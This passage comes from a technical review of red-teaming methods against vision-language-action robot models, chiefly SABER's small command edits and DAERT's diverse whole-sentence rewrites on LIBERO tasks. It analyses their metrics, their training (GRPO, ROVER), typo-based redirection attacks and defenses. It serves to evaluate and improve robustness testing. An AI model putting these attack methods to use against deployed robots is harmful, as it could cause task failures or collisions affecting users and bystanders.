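where B has only eight columns and A only eight rows. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, training adjusts about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The add-on for each objective is a file of about 75 MB, according to Wu and colleagues' project page. IntelligenceLab, which distributes the files, took the failure attacker from step 150 of GRPO.

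### Most of the damage is on the Goal suite

Wu and colleagues trained the attackers against π0.5 on the first seven tasks of each LIBERO suite, with eight episodes per task. They then tested the attackers on the other three tasks of each suite, against π0.5 and five VLAs not used in training. They ran five episodes per task, or 60 for each target.

The new tasks were similar to the old ones. For instance, all ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the attacker had already practised on commands about the same objects.

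This table gives averages over the six targets. Each column comes from the attacker trained for that objective:

| Suite | Success, original command | Success, edited command | Length of action sequence | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | × 1.95 | × 1.06 |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | × 1.44 | × 0.99 |
| Goal | 100% | 51.1% | × 2.56 | × 2.59 |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | × 1.15 | × 1.39 |
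| All | 93.9% | 73.3% | × 1.55 | × 1.33 |

With the edits, the six targets succeeded in 74 fewer of 360 rollouts, and 44 of those lost successes were on Goal. Successes fell by eight in 90 rollouts on both Spatial and Object. The overall drop is modest compared with the one Tong and colleagues report for their attacker.

Wu and colleagues suggest that Goal and Long are more vulnerable because they require more planning, whereas Spatial and Object depend on perception. This explanation doesn't fit the numbers well, because Goal tasks are the shortest, averaging 104 steps, and Long tasks, averaging 355, lost far less than Goal tasks did.

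A better explanation is that the robot needs the instruction on Goal but can often do without it elsewhere. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, gave π0.5 a blank instruction. It still succeeded 65% of the time on Spatial, 52% on Object and 72% on Long, but only 11% on Goal, about what it would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found a more extreme case, in which one type of robot model followed the instruction in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, and in none when the layout of the scene already identified it. Editing an instruction can't do much harm if the robot isn't using it, so a low score for SABER on Spatial is poor evidence that the robot understands varied language.

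The results for individual targets were:

| Target | Success, original command | Success, edited command | Points lost on Goal | Length of action sequence | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (used in training) | 96.7% | 80.0% | 46.7 | × 1.38 | × 1.27 |
| π0 | 91.7% | 65.0% | 46.7 | × 1.58 | × 1.17 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 98.3% | 83.3% | 46.7 | × 2.07 | × 1.21 |
| X-VLA | 86.7% | 66.7% | 33.3 | × 1.26 | × 1.31 |
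| InternVLA-M1 | 95.0% | 75.0% | 53.3 | × 1.45 | × 1.31 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 95.0% | 70.0% | 66.7 | × 1.55 | × 1.76 |

InternVLA-M1 and DeepThinkVLA produce intermediate reasoning before they act, but this did not protect them. DeepThinkVLA lost the most on the Goal suite, though the differences between targets are uncertain with 15 rollouts per suite.

The five unfamiliar robots lost 21.3 points on average, more than π0.5's 16.7. The attacker therefore didn't depend on quirks of the robot it trained against. This transfer is encouraging if the edits expose a weakness in language that many VLAs share, but edits that change the task would also transfer well, as with ERT's commands against GR-1.

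### Longer rollouts and more violations

A robot that completes its task can still waste time or knock things over, which an ordinary success rate doesn't measure. The other two objectives could therefore be useful, but the way Wu and colleagues measure them makes the results hard to interpret.

The average action sequence grew from 184 steps to 282. GR00T N1.5 had the largest increases, with sequences becoming 3.85 times as long on both Spatial and Goal. On Spatial, the other five targets' sequences became 1.57 times as long on average. In one case, X-VLA on Object, the sequences became slightly shorter.

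Wu and colleagues average the lengths of successful and failed rollouts together, so the extra steps could come mostly from failures. A robot that fails usually keeps moving until it reaches the step limit, so failures alone raise the average. For example, if successful rollouts take 100 steps, the limit is 300, and seven of 15 rollouts fail, the average rises to 193 steps, or 1.93 times the original length, even though no successful rollout became slower. The measured ratio for π0.5 on Goal was 1.87. Showing that an edit makes a robot inefficient would require comparing only successful rollouts.

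The number of constraint violations rose by a third on average, but it fell in seven of the 24 combinations of target and suite:

| Target and suite | Violations, original command | Violations, edited command | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-M1, Spatial | 476 | 130 | 0.27 |
| π0, Spatial | 551 | 326 | 0.59 |
| InternVLA-M1, Object | 639 | 493 | 0.77 |
| GR00T N1.5, Long | 919 | 778 | 0.85 |
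| X-VLA, Object | 828 | 726 | 0.88 |
| GR00T N1.5, Object | 644 | 596 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, Spatial | 571 | 550 | 0.96 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that a changed instruction can occasionally trigger safer or more efficient behaviour. Or the robot may simply have done less. An arm that hovers over the table without picking anything up will rarely collide with anything, so the count would improve even though the task failed.

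Even under the original commands, the robots averaged 618 violations per episode, or more than three per step, in rollouts that nearly always succeeded. The measure therefore probably includes a lot of harmless contact, such as a gripper touching the bowl it is carrying. Violations also accumulate with time. On Goal they increased by a factor of 2.59, almost the same factor by which the other attacker lengthened the rollouts. If the violation attacker lengthened them by a similar factor, the robots committed about as many violations per step as before. Counting violations per step, or counting serious collisions separately, would test safety better.

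### What training added

Wu and colleagues also compare SABER with the untrained GPT-5 mini on the other two objectives and the size of the edits. SABER's scores in this comparison match its results on π0.5, the robot it trained against, so the comparison favours SABER.

| Attacker | Points of success lost | Length of action sequence | Constraint violations | Tool uses | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
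| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 14.5 | × 1.37 | × 1.25 | 3.93 | 168.8 |
| SABER | 16.7 | × 1.38 | × 1.27 | 3.10 | 76.5 |

The two attackers are statistically tied in effectiveness, since the standard error of the difference in success is about 7 points. Detecting a true gap of 2.2 points would take roughly 2,600 episodes for each attacker. For comparison, when Li and colleagues accidentally repeated a test of the original OpenVLA, the results from the two identical set-ups differed by 2.0 points over 250 episodes.

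The difference in editing is much larger. SABER used 21% fewer tools and made 55% fewer character edits than GPT-5 mini. Smaller edits make it easier to locate the cause of a failure, though GPT-5 mini was never trained with a penalty on long edits. SABER is also a much smaller model, which a developer can run without paying for a commercial service.

It is less clear how much of this came from reinforcement learning. SABER's attacker began by imitating GPT-5 mini, so we would expect similar effectiveness if the imitation succeeded. Wu and colleagues don't report results for an attacker that stopped after this supervised stage, which would help separate the two effects. They did test an attacker trained by GRPO without the supervised stage, and it lowered success by only 8.7 points.

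The table in their paper therefore puts the benefit of the warm-up at 8.0 points, but the text puts it at 5.8. The second figure is the difference between 8.7 and GPT-5 mini's 14.5, so Wu and colleagues may have used the wrong attacker for the comparison in the text. The evidence is thin either way, because with 60 episodes per attacker, an 8-point difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. Some of the published rates can't come from 60 episodes, since 88.0% of 60 is 52.8, which isn't a whole number. Wu and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used a different number of episodes, which would change the uncertainty.

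The SABER paper argues that without the warm-up, the attacker learned to make small edits that had little effect. It made 11.8 character edits per episode, against 76.5 for the full version. But elsewhere the paper reports that the full version makes only 13.0 edits when its objective is task failure. The 76.5 figure also appears in the comparison with GPT-5 mini, where it seems to be an average over all three objectives. If 13.0 is the right number, the two attackers made almost equally few edits, and the one with the warm-up chose better ones. That would still be a good reason for a warm-up, but a different one from preventing the attacker from over-optimising for small edits.

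### The missing comparison with random edits

None of these comparisons includes an attacker that picks its edits at random. SABER uses randomness only when GPT-5 mini tries out tool sequences for the warm-up. A random attacker with the same tools and about 13 character edits would have been an informative baseline, since random word swaps did 90% as much damage as trained ones for DR-Attacker.

The work of Zhan and colleagues offers a rough substitute. They shuffled the words of LIBERO commands, and separately replaced each word by a blank marker with a fixed probability, using no search or training. The table shows the success of π0.5 under these changes and under SABER's edits:

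| Change to the command | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 98.4% | 97.2% | 89.6% |
| Shuffled word order | 96.4% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 90.8% |
| 20% of words masked | 95.0% | 97.4% | 89.6% | 88.6% |
| 40% of words masked | 87.2% | 90.8% | 67.6% | 85.2% |
| 60% of words masked | 71.8% | 79.2% | 43.4% | 83.8% |
| SABER's edits (three tasks per suite) | 93.3% | 93.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |

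Shuffling the words has almost no effect, so π0.5 evidently relies much more on which words are present than on their order. SABER clearly has a larger effect than shuffling. On Goal, its 10 or so character edits do more damage than masking 40% of the words at random, but less than masking 60%. Masking 40% of "put the bowl on the plate" removes two or three words, and if one of them is "plate", no one could tell where the bowl should go.

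π0 was more fragile. Masking just 20% of the words cut its success on Spatial from 96.8% to 53.4%, whereas in Wu and colleagues' test SABER's edits cut it from 100% to 86.7%. Random damage can therefore exceed the trained attacker's, at least for one robot and suite.

The two groups used different versions of the robot models and different sets of tasks, so these comparisons are only approximate. Test conditions can greatly affect the results. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied typing errors, paraphrases, vague wording and distracting clauses to LIBERO commands, also without a search. Together these reduced π0.5's success rate by about a third, although Zhan and colleagues found that paraphrases did not reduce it. A random baseline for SABER would have to use the same robots, tasks and step limits.

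### Which edits keep the task the same

SABER's formal definition requires edits to be "tool-valid", meaning that the tools can carry them out, but it doesn't require the edited command to describe the original task. The attacker, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, can't check this against the scene because it reads only text. If it removes "white" from a command about a white mug, it can't see whether there is a second mug on the table.

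Counting characters doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Changing "stove" to "hot plate" takes seven character edits and keeps the task the same, while changing "plate" to "stove" takes only four and sends the bowl somewhere else. The penalty therefore favours the invalid edit, and so does the failure reward. Wu and colleagues found that word edits came to dominate during training. These include swapping or removing attributes, which can easily change a task.

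Added clauses cause a different problem for each objective. A clause asking the robot to inspect every object first should make the action sequence longer, and one asking it to press harder should increase the force. In both cases, the attacker would earn its reward because the robot followed the instruction. The attacker for longer sequences averages 122 character edits, enough for a whole sentence of this kind.

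An added clause can also make a robot fail more often while leaving the task intact. Zhan and colleagues wrote several such clauses for the Goal suite. π0.5 succeeded 93.2% of the time with an opening like "Once you've got a steady hold", close to its normal rate, but only 68.6% of the time with "Regardless of the drawers being open or closed". The second clause mentions an object from another task but doesn't ask the robot to do anything with it, so the extra failures are fair evidence of a weakness. The effect also depends heavily on the robot. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT and a model called AVA-VLA almost never succeeded with even the mildest distracting clauses, while the other five robots kept 60–73% of their successes.

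Wu and colleagues did not check whether SABER's edits preserved the meaning of the instructions, so it is hard to say how many of the successful ones were invalid. Li and colleagues show that invalid edits can be common even when no one is trying to cause failures. They asked a language model for paraphrases that preserved every object and goal, and kept only those that a second language model judged equivalent. One of the researchers then read 240 of the paraphrases and judged that 78 (32%) had changed the task. When Li and colleagues recalculated their results with only the valid paraphrases, the estimated losses stayed within the original margins of error, so the invalid ones had not created the effect. Invalid edits may explain more of SABER's results, because its reward favours edits that change the task.

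Typing errors are the safest of SABER's edits, since most people can still understand the text. The trained attackers made little use of them, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the limits on tool uses and edits. But in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) found that very small errors can make a robot complete a different task, such as putting the bowl on the plate instead of the stove. The edited command had to be close to the original text, readable, free of words that describe another task, and still recognisable as the original command. "Put the bowl on the staove" meets these conditions. For π0.5, they found a successful edit in 97.5% of the episodes they tested, with a median of about 2.6 character changes.

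That success rate is not directly comparable with SABER's. Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran a new search for each episode and kept the starting position fixed, so each error only had to work from the position where it was found. They also guided the search with the robot's movements, which reveal much more than whether a rollout succeeded. SABER's attacker must edit instructions for new tasks without a search. Still, the result shows that character edits are not inherently weak, and that SABER could have used a stricter definition of a valid edit.

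The type of edit also determines which defense works. Puthumanaillam and colleagues passed commands through a spelling corrector before π0.5 read them. On Goal, this cut their attack's success rate from 95.1% to 31.8% and preserved 96.9% of the robot's normal performance. A spelling corrector would not correct "hot plate" or any other correctly spelled word that SABER substitutes.

For the Goal suite, existing rollouts could help to show whether a robot that failed its original task had followed the edited command. Because the ten tasks share a scene, a program could test the end of each failed rollout against the success checks of the other nine tasks. If the bowl ends up on the stove and the edited command names the stove, the robot followed the command and the edit was invalid. If the command still names the plate, the robot made a genuine mistake. Puthumanaillam and colleagues already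 check for a second outcome in this way.

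## DAERT: an attacker trained to find many different failures

SABER's failure attacker changes about 13 characters of a command. DAERT (Diversity-Aware Embodied Red Teaming), which Tong and colleagues published in April 2026, rewrites the whole command. It is trained to find many different commands on which the robot fails, as well as to achieve a high failure rate. Tong and colleagues tested it against π0 and OpenVLA on several simulated benchmarks and report that average task success fell from 93.33% to 5.85%.

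*Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, an entry in the software company Promptfoo's catalogue of AI weaknesses, reproduces three of the rewrites second-hand. "Put the milk in the basket" becomes a 29-word command to retrieve the carton "from its current position", orient it correctly and deposit it gently "without disturbing any other objects on the floor". A command about a black bowl grows from seven words to 34 and ends with nearly the same phrase. The third tells the robot to activate the stove's "power source" by rotating its knob and then place a moka pot precisely on the heating element. On average, the rewrites are about four times as long as the originals.

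### How large the fall is

SABER's targets started from nearly the same average and fell only to 73.3%, and strong models score 46–76% on the ordinary paraphrases of LIBERO-Para. Distance from the original wording seems to matter, though, and DAERT's rewrites are very distant. *CoBoVLA* also reports a LIBERO-Para score that gives more weight to successes on paraphrases further from the original. The large model Xiaomi-Robotics-0 gets 76.0% on the plain average and 69.2 on the weighted score, so its failures are concentrated among the distant paraphrases.

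A language model can write distant paraphrases without being trained as an attacker. Watts and Cui asked one for convoluted versions of LIBERO commands, and π0.5's success fell from 97% to 47% on tasks from its fine-tuning set. With Embodied Red Teaming, a single well-designed prompt lowered OpenVLA's success at picking up a can from 76% to 31%. These tests used other robots or other tasks, so subtracting their results from DAERT's would not measure the benefit of training. But they suggest that long, formal commands can cause much of the drop in success without a trained attacker. The fairest baseline for a trained attacker is the same language model without the training, prompted for rewrites of the same length and style.

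Tong and colleagues also wanted DAERT's instructions to be varied, so they designed it to avoid mode collapse. They report that it consistently finds a wider range of more effective instructions. The three examples from Promptfoo look rather alike, with formal verbs, adverbs and several steps in each, but three sentences chosen for illustration are too few to judge the variety of its output.

### Valuing a word by what could follow it

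DAERT's training relies on evaluating a uniform policy, which picks every word at random. Two of DAERT's developers, Haoran He and Ling Pan, had already applied this idea to mathematical reasoning in a method called ROVER, described in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word). Let s be the text so far and a a possible next word. ROVER's value Q(s, a) is the probability of success if the model adds a and then chooses all later words at random, each with equal probability. For the last word, Q is simply the reward, 1 or 0. For earlier words it is an average over the words that could come next:

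Q(s, a) = (1/n) Σ Q(s′, a′), summed over the n possible next words a′,

where s′ is the text after adding a. The model then samples its next word with probability

p(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / ρ ).

The temperature ρ controls how strongly the choice favours high values.

Suppose an attacker can begin a command with "activate" or "switch". Two of the four possible endings after "activate" make the robot fail, and one of the four after "switch" does, so the values are 0.5 and 0.25. At a temperature of 0.25, the exponentials are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, so the attacker chooses "activate" with probability 0.73 and "switch" with probability 0.27. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.44, and at 0.05 the attacker would choose "activate" more than 99% of the time.

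In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a word depends on what the current model tends to write after it. If an attacker rarely follows "switch" with the ending that works, "switch" gets a low value, so the attacker writes it less and becomes less likely to find that ending. Values computed under random continuation don't depend on what the attacker tends to write, so the value of "switch" stays at 0.25.

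He and colleagues prove that always taking the highest-valued word is optimal under three conditions: each choice fully determines the next text, different choices never lead back to the same text, and the final reward is either 0 or one fixed positive number. A word's value is zero exactly when no continuation succeeds. If any success is reachable, the highest-valued word has a positive value, so a success is still reachable after choosing it. Repeating this choice at every word therefore ends in a success. Since all successes earn the same reward, reaching any of them is optimal.

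But always taking the highest-valued word produces the same text every time, so He and colleagues sample words instead. They also prove a lower bound on how often the sampler succeeds, and this bound approaches the optimum as the temperature falls towards zero.

### What the training does in practice

Choosing words completely at random would be useless for writing commands. With 1,000 possible words at each of ten positions, there are 10³⁰ possible commands. Even if a trillion of them were sensible and made the robot fail, a random command would be one of those with probability 10⁻¹⁸. The value of every word would be practically zero, so the attacker would choose its words at random. If commands weren't checked for validity, nearly every word would instead have a high value, because gibberish usually makes a robot fail.

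He and colleagues therefore start from a trained language model and let it write the samples. They define the value through the model's own probabilities:

Q(s, a) = ρ [ log p(a | s) − log p_old(a | s) ],

where p_old is the model at the start of the current round of training. A positive value means that the word has become more likely during the round. Training moves Q towards the target

r − r̄ + (1/n) Σ Q(s′, a′),

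in which r is the reward for the whole text and r̄ is the average reward of the group sampled for the same prompt.

If one command in a group of four makes the robot fail, its r − r̄ is 0.75. At ρ = 1, the first part of the target alone would then multiply the probability of the command's words by e^0.75, or about 2.1. Two equally successful commands in the same group have the same target factor, even if one was much more common at the start. In the earlier illustration, one policy-gradient update raised the ratio between "hot plate" and "cooker" from two to four. If ROVER's update reached its targets, "hot plate" would rise from 20% to about 36% and "cooker" from 10% to 18%, keeping the ratio at two. This works only if both commands are sampled, so a very rare command can still disappear.

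The second part of the target discourages the model from narrowing its later choices. Suppose two next words were equally likely and one has since risen to 90%. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.8 and 0.2, and their logarithms average −0.51. At ρ = 1, this cuts the target for the preceding word from 0.75 to 0.24. When He and colleagues removed this part, the variety of the model's choices collapsed and the model solved far fewer problems when allowed many attempts. Multiplying this part by five also hurt performance, because it outweighed the reward.

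Unlike GRPO, ROVER does not divide the centred reward by the group's standard deviation. A lone failure in a group of 16 therefore gets a centred reward of 0.94 instead of GRPO's advantage of +3.87, so the attacker learns less from a failure that happened by chance.

The theorem is a weak guarantee for the practical method, because that method departs from the theory. In a toy test by He and colleagues, ROVER had to find four successful three-letter sequences made from A, B, C and D. They report that at temperature 1 it found all four and succeeded 100% of the time. If letters can repeat, sampling from the exact random-continuation values at that temperature would succeed only about 14% of the time. ROVER probably does better because it measures each round's gains relative to the previous model, so the gains accumulate. If the values didn't change, twenty rounds at temperature 1 would have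 the same effect as one round at 0.05.

### Comparisons with GRPO

The most detailed comparisons between ROVER and GRPO come from number puzzles and mathematics. In the puzzles, a model combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target, and a puzzle can have many correct answers. He et al. trained a 3-billion-parameter model that could solve almost none of them at first. After about 400 training steps, ROVER had overtaken GRPO and two versions of GRPO designed to preserve variety. On one puzzle, ROVER found 17 different correct equations, compared with three for GRPO.

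They also trained two larger models on mathematics. The table gives the average share of problems solved in one attempt, over six mathematics tests and one science test:

| Training method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| DAPO | 34.8% | 41.1% |
| ROVER | 36.5% | 48.4% |

The gain over GRPO is 8.7 points for the larger model but only 1.2 for the smaller one. With 256 attempts at each problem, the larger model's lead over the best alternative grew to 16.8 points on three competition tests. This second result is more relevant to testing, because an attacker that repeats one idea gains little from more attempts.

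He and colleagues also had a language model sort correct solutions by strategy. ROVER used 17.6% more distinct strategies than the average of the other methods, but only 6.8% more than GRPO. GRPO kept most of its variety on this measure, so the puzzle with 17 equations probably overstates the typical difference.

None of these tasks involves the noise or slow rollouts of robot tasks. At 64 rollouts per training step, 400 steps would take 25,600 rollouts. He et al. say their evidence is limited to mathematical reasoning with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and that the assumptions may fail when a model uses tools or receives feedback along the way.

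### Failure rates between 0 and 1

The optimality proof assumes that all of the attacker's successes are equally good. It does not hold when success is measured by a command's failure rate over several rollouts, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose beginning A has four endings. One makes the robot fail every time, and the other three never do. Beginning B also has four endings, each with a failure rate of 50%. Averaged over the endings, A has a value of 0.25 and B has a value of 0.5, so the greedy rule picks B and can never write the best attack. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example from a small maze. Entering the left path gives a reward of −20, followed by either +100 or −80, while the right path always gives 4. The best route goes left and earns a total of 80, but a random walker that goes left averages −10.

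Sampling softens the problem for the attacker, depending on the temperature:

| Rule | Probability of the command that always fails | Probability of each command that fails half the time | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, ρ = 1 | 21% | 14% | 49% |
| Sampling, ρ = 0.25 | 25% | 18% | 62% |
| Sampling, ρ = 0.05 | 0.7% | 25% | 50% |
| Highest value only | 0% | 100% for whichever it picks | 50% |

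At the middle temperature, the attacker writes the best command more often than any other command, because once it has chosen A it nearly always picks the right ending. Lowering the temperature here makes the sampler lose the best attack, although under the theorem it should bring the sampler closer to the optimum.

Using the result of a single rollout would make the reward yes-or-no again, but would leave the values at 0.25 and 0.5. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that a reward between 0 and 1 can act as the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and a failure rate is such a probability. However, the theorem covers only branches that the attacker controls, and the last branch of the tree is now random.

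A threshold repairs the proof. If only commands with a failure rate of at least 80% count as successes, A keeps its value of 0.25 and B's drops to zero. But the attacker then learns nothing from the difference between 80% and 100%. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a similar loss in models that draw boxes around objects in photographs. Models trained with a threshold did well near it but worse when the test required more accurate boxes. Thresholds also need reliable measurements. With five rollouts and a threshold of four failures, a command that fails half the time passes 19% of the time, so B's average value would be 0.19, not far below A's.

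An attacker that aims at variety often does well to prefer B, because B leads to four commands that cause failures and A leads to only one. If a whole family of phrasings causes failures, users are more likely to come across one of them, and developers get more varied examples for retraining. A single failing command surrounded by harmless ones may be a quirk, but it is still worth finding if people often say it, as they might with "switch on the hot plate". Random continuation doesn't account for how often people use a phrase.

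The same preference might explain the style of DAERT's rewrites. If nearly every sentence that begins with an elaborate clause makes π0 fail, that beginning has a higher value than a plain one, which can end in many harmless ways. The attacker would then find many failures within one elaborate style, and a developer who wanted slang or very short commands would have to ask for them, as Q-DIG does.

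The KL penalty can also keep the attacker's commands varied. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with yes-or-no rewards, the trained model approaches the starting model restricted to its successful outputs, in their original proportions, as the penalty weakens toward zero. But if the rewards are failure rates instead, only the commands with the highest rate remain in that limit.

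### When a rewrite adds demands

The command "Put the milk in the basket without disturbing any other objects" adds a requirement to the original, but the success check tests only whether the milk ended up in the basket. A robot that fails this check has disobeyed both commands, so the failure counts. In contrast, a robot could obey Embodied Red Teaming's command to open the drawer fully and still fail the task.

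We can therefore test a rewrite by asking whether carrying out the new command would always achieve the original goal. Rewrites that add demands or specify how to do the task, such as by turning the stove's knob, pass this test, but those that drop or replace the goal fail.

An instruction can pass and still be invalid, because the robot must also be able to carry it out. If the milk is wedged between two cartons, the robot may be unable to lift it without touching them, and a careful robot might reasonably hold back. A robot that moves gently could also reach the step limit with the milk still in its gripper, and the check would record a language failure when the robot was only slow. Raising the limit for longer commands would show how often this happens.

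Added descriptions are riskier than added demands. In the bowl example, the rewrite calls the bowl "matte-finished", places it next to the plate and says the plate is striped. If any of these details is false, the command may describe nothing in the scene, or the wrong thing. LIBERO's Spatial suite has two identical bowls, so a rewrite that places the bowl beside the plate helps if that is the right bowl but sends the robot to the wrong one if it isn't.

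The success check never tests the extra demands. A robot that knocks over three cartons and then drops the milk in the basket passes, so the success rate under such a command is an upper limit on how often the robot fully obeyed. As a repair, Promptfoo suggests using a language model to simplify elaborate commands before they reach the robot. Watts and Cui tried something similar, using rewriting rules based on earlier rollouts. The rules raised π0's success by 16–27% in relative terms on tasks that had not contributed to them, including under convoluted commands. But a rewriter that deletes "without disturbing any other objects" would improve the score by discarding part of the request, which a user with a glass of water on the table would want kept.

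### What a similarity score can check

An attacker that writes thousands of sentences needs an automatic check that each rewrite keeps the original instruction's meaning. A common choice is a similarity score from a separate language model. Some of these models compare the two sentences' embeddings. Others take both sentences together as input and output a score, after training on pairs that people rated. The program rejects a rewrite if its score falls below a threshold.

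Such a score reliably catches gibberish and changes of subject, but it is much weaker at catching small changes that alter the task. For example, "put the milk in the basket" and "take the milk out of the basket" share a topic and most of their words. *Sentence Smith* (2025) generates similarly worded pairs with different meanings to test embeddings, for instance by inserting a negation.

A comparison of embeddings also gives the same score whichever command is the original, but the validity of a rewrite depends on which command came first. Carrying out the milk command with the added demand guarantees the original goal. If the longer command were the original task, carrying out the shorter one would not guarantee its goal. A score based only on text also doesn't show whether the scene contains a second bowl.

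The threshold is a compromise as well. A strict one rejects the distant rewrites that add variety, while a loose one lets through rewrites that change the task. *SPARTA* (2025), which tests models that outline objects in an image from a description, used a language model as the judge. It treats detecting valid paraphrases as a critical step, but found this hard to do reliably and added further filters. One rewrite from its tests turned "the sauce" into a component that is "neither the main ingredient nor the garnish" but is spread over the plate in a somewhat fluid form. A person would have to see the plate to judge whether this describes the sauce.

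Training makes any weakness in the filter matter more. Suppose 10% of an untrained attacker's rewrites change the task, and the filter catches 90% of those and passes every valid one. Only about 1% of the accepted rewrites are then invalid. Suppose also that the invalid ones always make the robot fail the original check, while each valid one does so 20% of the time. By the formula for the best attacker under a KL penalty, training would raise the invalid share of accepted rewrites to 21% at β = 0.25 and 97% at β = 0.1, because the attacker learns to write the invalid rewrites that the filter misses. This is the worst case, since it assumes that no valid rewrite makes the robot fail often. If many valid rewrites do, as is probably true for π0, training would favor the invalid ones less.

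A filter's accuracy on ordinary paraphrases is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a trained attacker's output. People would need to look at the scene and judge which commands in a random sample of the final ones are valid, then recalculate the failure rate using only those.

### Transfer of whole-sentence rewrites

Promptfoo lists 3D-Diffuser, the main target of Embodied Red Teaming, among the models affected by DAERT's rewrites, alongside π0 and OpenVLA. Long rewrites may well carry over between robots more easily than small edits, because each contains several changes and any one of them may be enough to cause a failure. For example, if a rewrite makes five changes and each has an independent 30% chance of making a second robot fail, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. The two robots could then fail for different reasons.

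Single edits give a better idea of which weaknesses robots share. Watts and Cui found that replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's success by 19 points and π0.5's by 56, so both have that weakness. Other edits had different effects even from one task to another. Adding "purple" to a command about an eggplant raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

DAERT's failures are also harder to diagnose than SABER's because each command contains more changes. When a robot fails on a 29-word command, the cause could be "retrieve", "woven", the demand about orientation or the length. Developers could find the cause by removing one change at a time and repeating the rollouts. For the milk command, testing six shortened versions 50 times each would take 300 rollouts. If the robot succeeds again only when "orient it correctly for insertion" is removed, it has trouble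 with that phrase. If removing any one phrase makes no difference, several may each be enough to cause failure, and adding each to the plain command would show which.

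## A study of wording: when robot models use the instruction and when they ignore it

A low failure rate, such as the one SABER produced on the Spatial suite, can mean either that the target copes well with varied language or that it barely uses the instruction. In an October 2026 study of π0 and π0.5, Watts and Cui found that one model's use of the instruction varied considerably between tasks.

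### Commands that differ by one edit

Watts and Cui looked for commands that differ by a single edit, such as a swapped noun, an added colour or a capital letter. A language model first wrote many rephrasings of each task, and the robot tried them in simulation. They then prompted for sets of similar commands whose success rates might differ sharply. The robot tried each command in these sets many more times, once on each of 50 layouts for π0.5 and three times on each of 24 layouts for π0. All the commands in a set used the same layouts and random seeds, so an easy layout couldn't favour one of them.

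To decide whether a difference was significant, they used a two-proportion z test. For success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n rollouts, with average p̄,

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( 2 p̄ (1 − p̄) / n ).

A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 50 rollouts on each side of a comparison, 30 successes against 20 give z = 2.0, just above the threshold. For π0.5, the researchers also required a gap of at least 18 points.

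They removed ambiguous sets for π0.5 by hand but did not correct for the number of comparisons. A strict correction for the 426 pairs they tested on π0.5 would require a z of about 3.85, or a gap of 39 points when success is around 50%. The difference between "switch on the stove" (100%) and "switch on the hot plate" (2%) has a z of 9.8, so it would easily remain significant. The 20-point drop for π0.5 when "black" was added to "bowl" might not remain significant.

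Most of the large effects involved tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning set. There, 44% of the pairs showed a significant gap of at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other LIBERO tasks, which is no more than chance could produce. Convoluted commands showed the same pattern:

| Wording | 10 tasks in the fine-tuning set | 18 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own command | 97% | 52% |
| Convoluted | 47% | 48% |
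| Best wording found | 99% | 66% |

Watts and Cui suggest that the robot attends to language only where training has taught it to. The first two rows support this, but the last row complicates it. If π0.5 ignored the words on the other tasks, no change of wording could have gained 14 points. The average may also have stayed flat because some tasks nearly always work and others never do, which leaves little for a convoluted command to change. Running the 18 tasks with an empty instruction would help settle this, but the study reports no such test.

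The wording of commands explained much of π0's apparent failure to generalise. Watts and Cui call a task familiar if every noun in its command appears in the robot's training instructions. With the benchmark's commands, π0 scored 21 points higher on five familiar tasks than on seven unfamiliar ones. They then searched for the best command for each task, using a loop much like Embodied Red Teaming's but keeping the commands that succeeded. Three rounds of 16 rephrasings cut the gap to 3 points, so the robot could evidently do more of the unfamiliar tasks than its original scores suggested. This is less surprising because they defined unfamiliarity by vocabulary, which rephrasing can change.

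Plain, specific names usually worked best. Lower-case "pepsi" never appeared in the training data but did 39 points better than "soda". Adding a colour helped π0 with unfamiliar nouns (by 42 points for "black keyboard") but hurt with familiar ones (by 22 points for "yellow plate").

### Nonsense that still works

Two benchmarks from 2025 had already raised the possibility that robots ignore their instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robot models under seven kinds of change, including moved cameras, new lighting and rewritten instructions. Rewriting the instructions lowered scores by 14 to 50 points. The average drop was 25 points, the second-smallest among the seven kinds of change. Some of the rewrites were hard even for a person to understand. One turned "push the plate to the front of the stove" into a command to propel "the flat surface used for holding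 food" towards an area for adjusting heat.

To find out why the loss was so small, Fei and colleagues gave the robots a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well as before on the Object suite. They then changed the target object, in both the instruction and the success check, to another object in the scene. Success fell almost to zero because the robots usually carried on with the original task. For example, one robot picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

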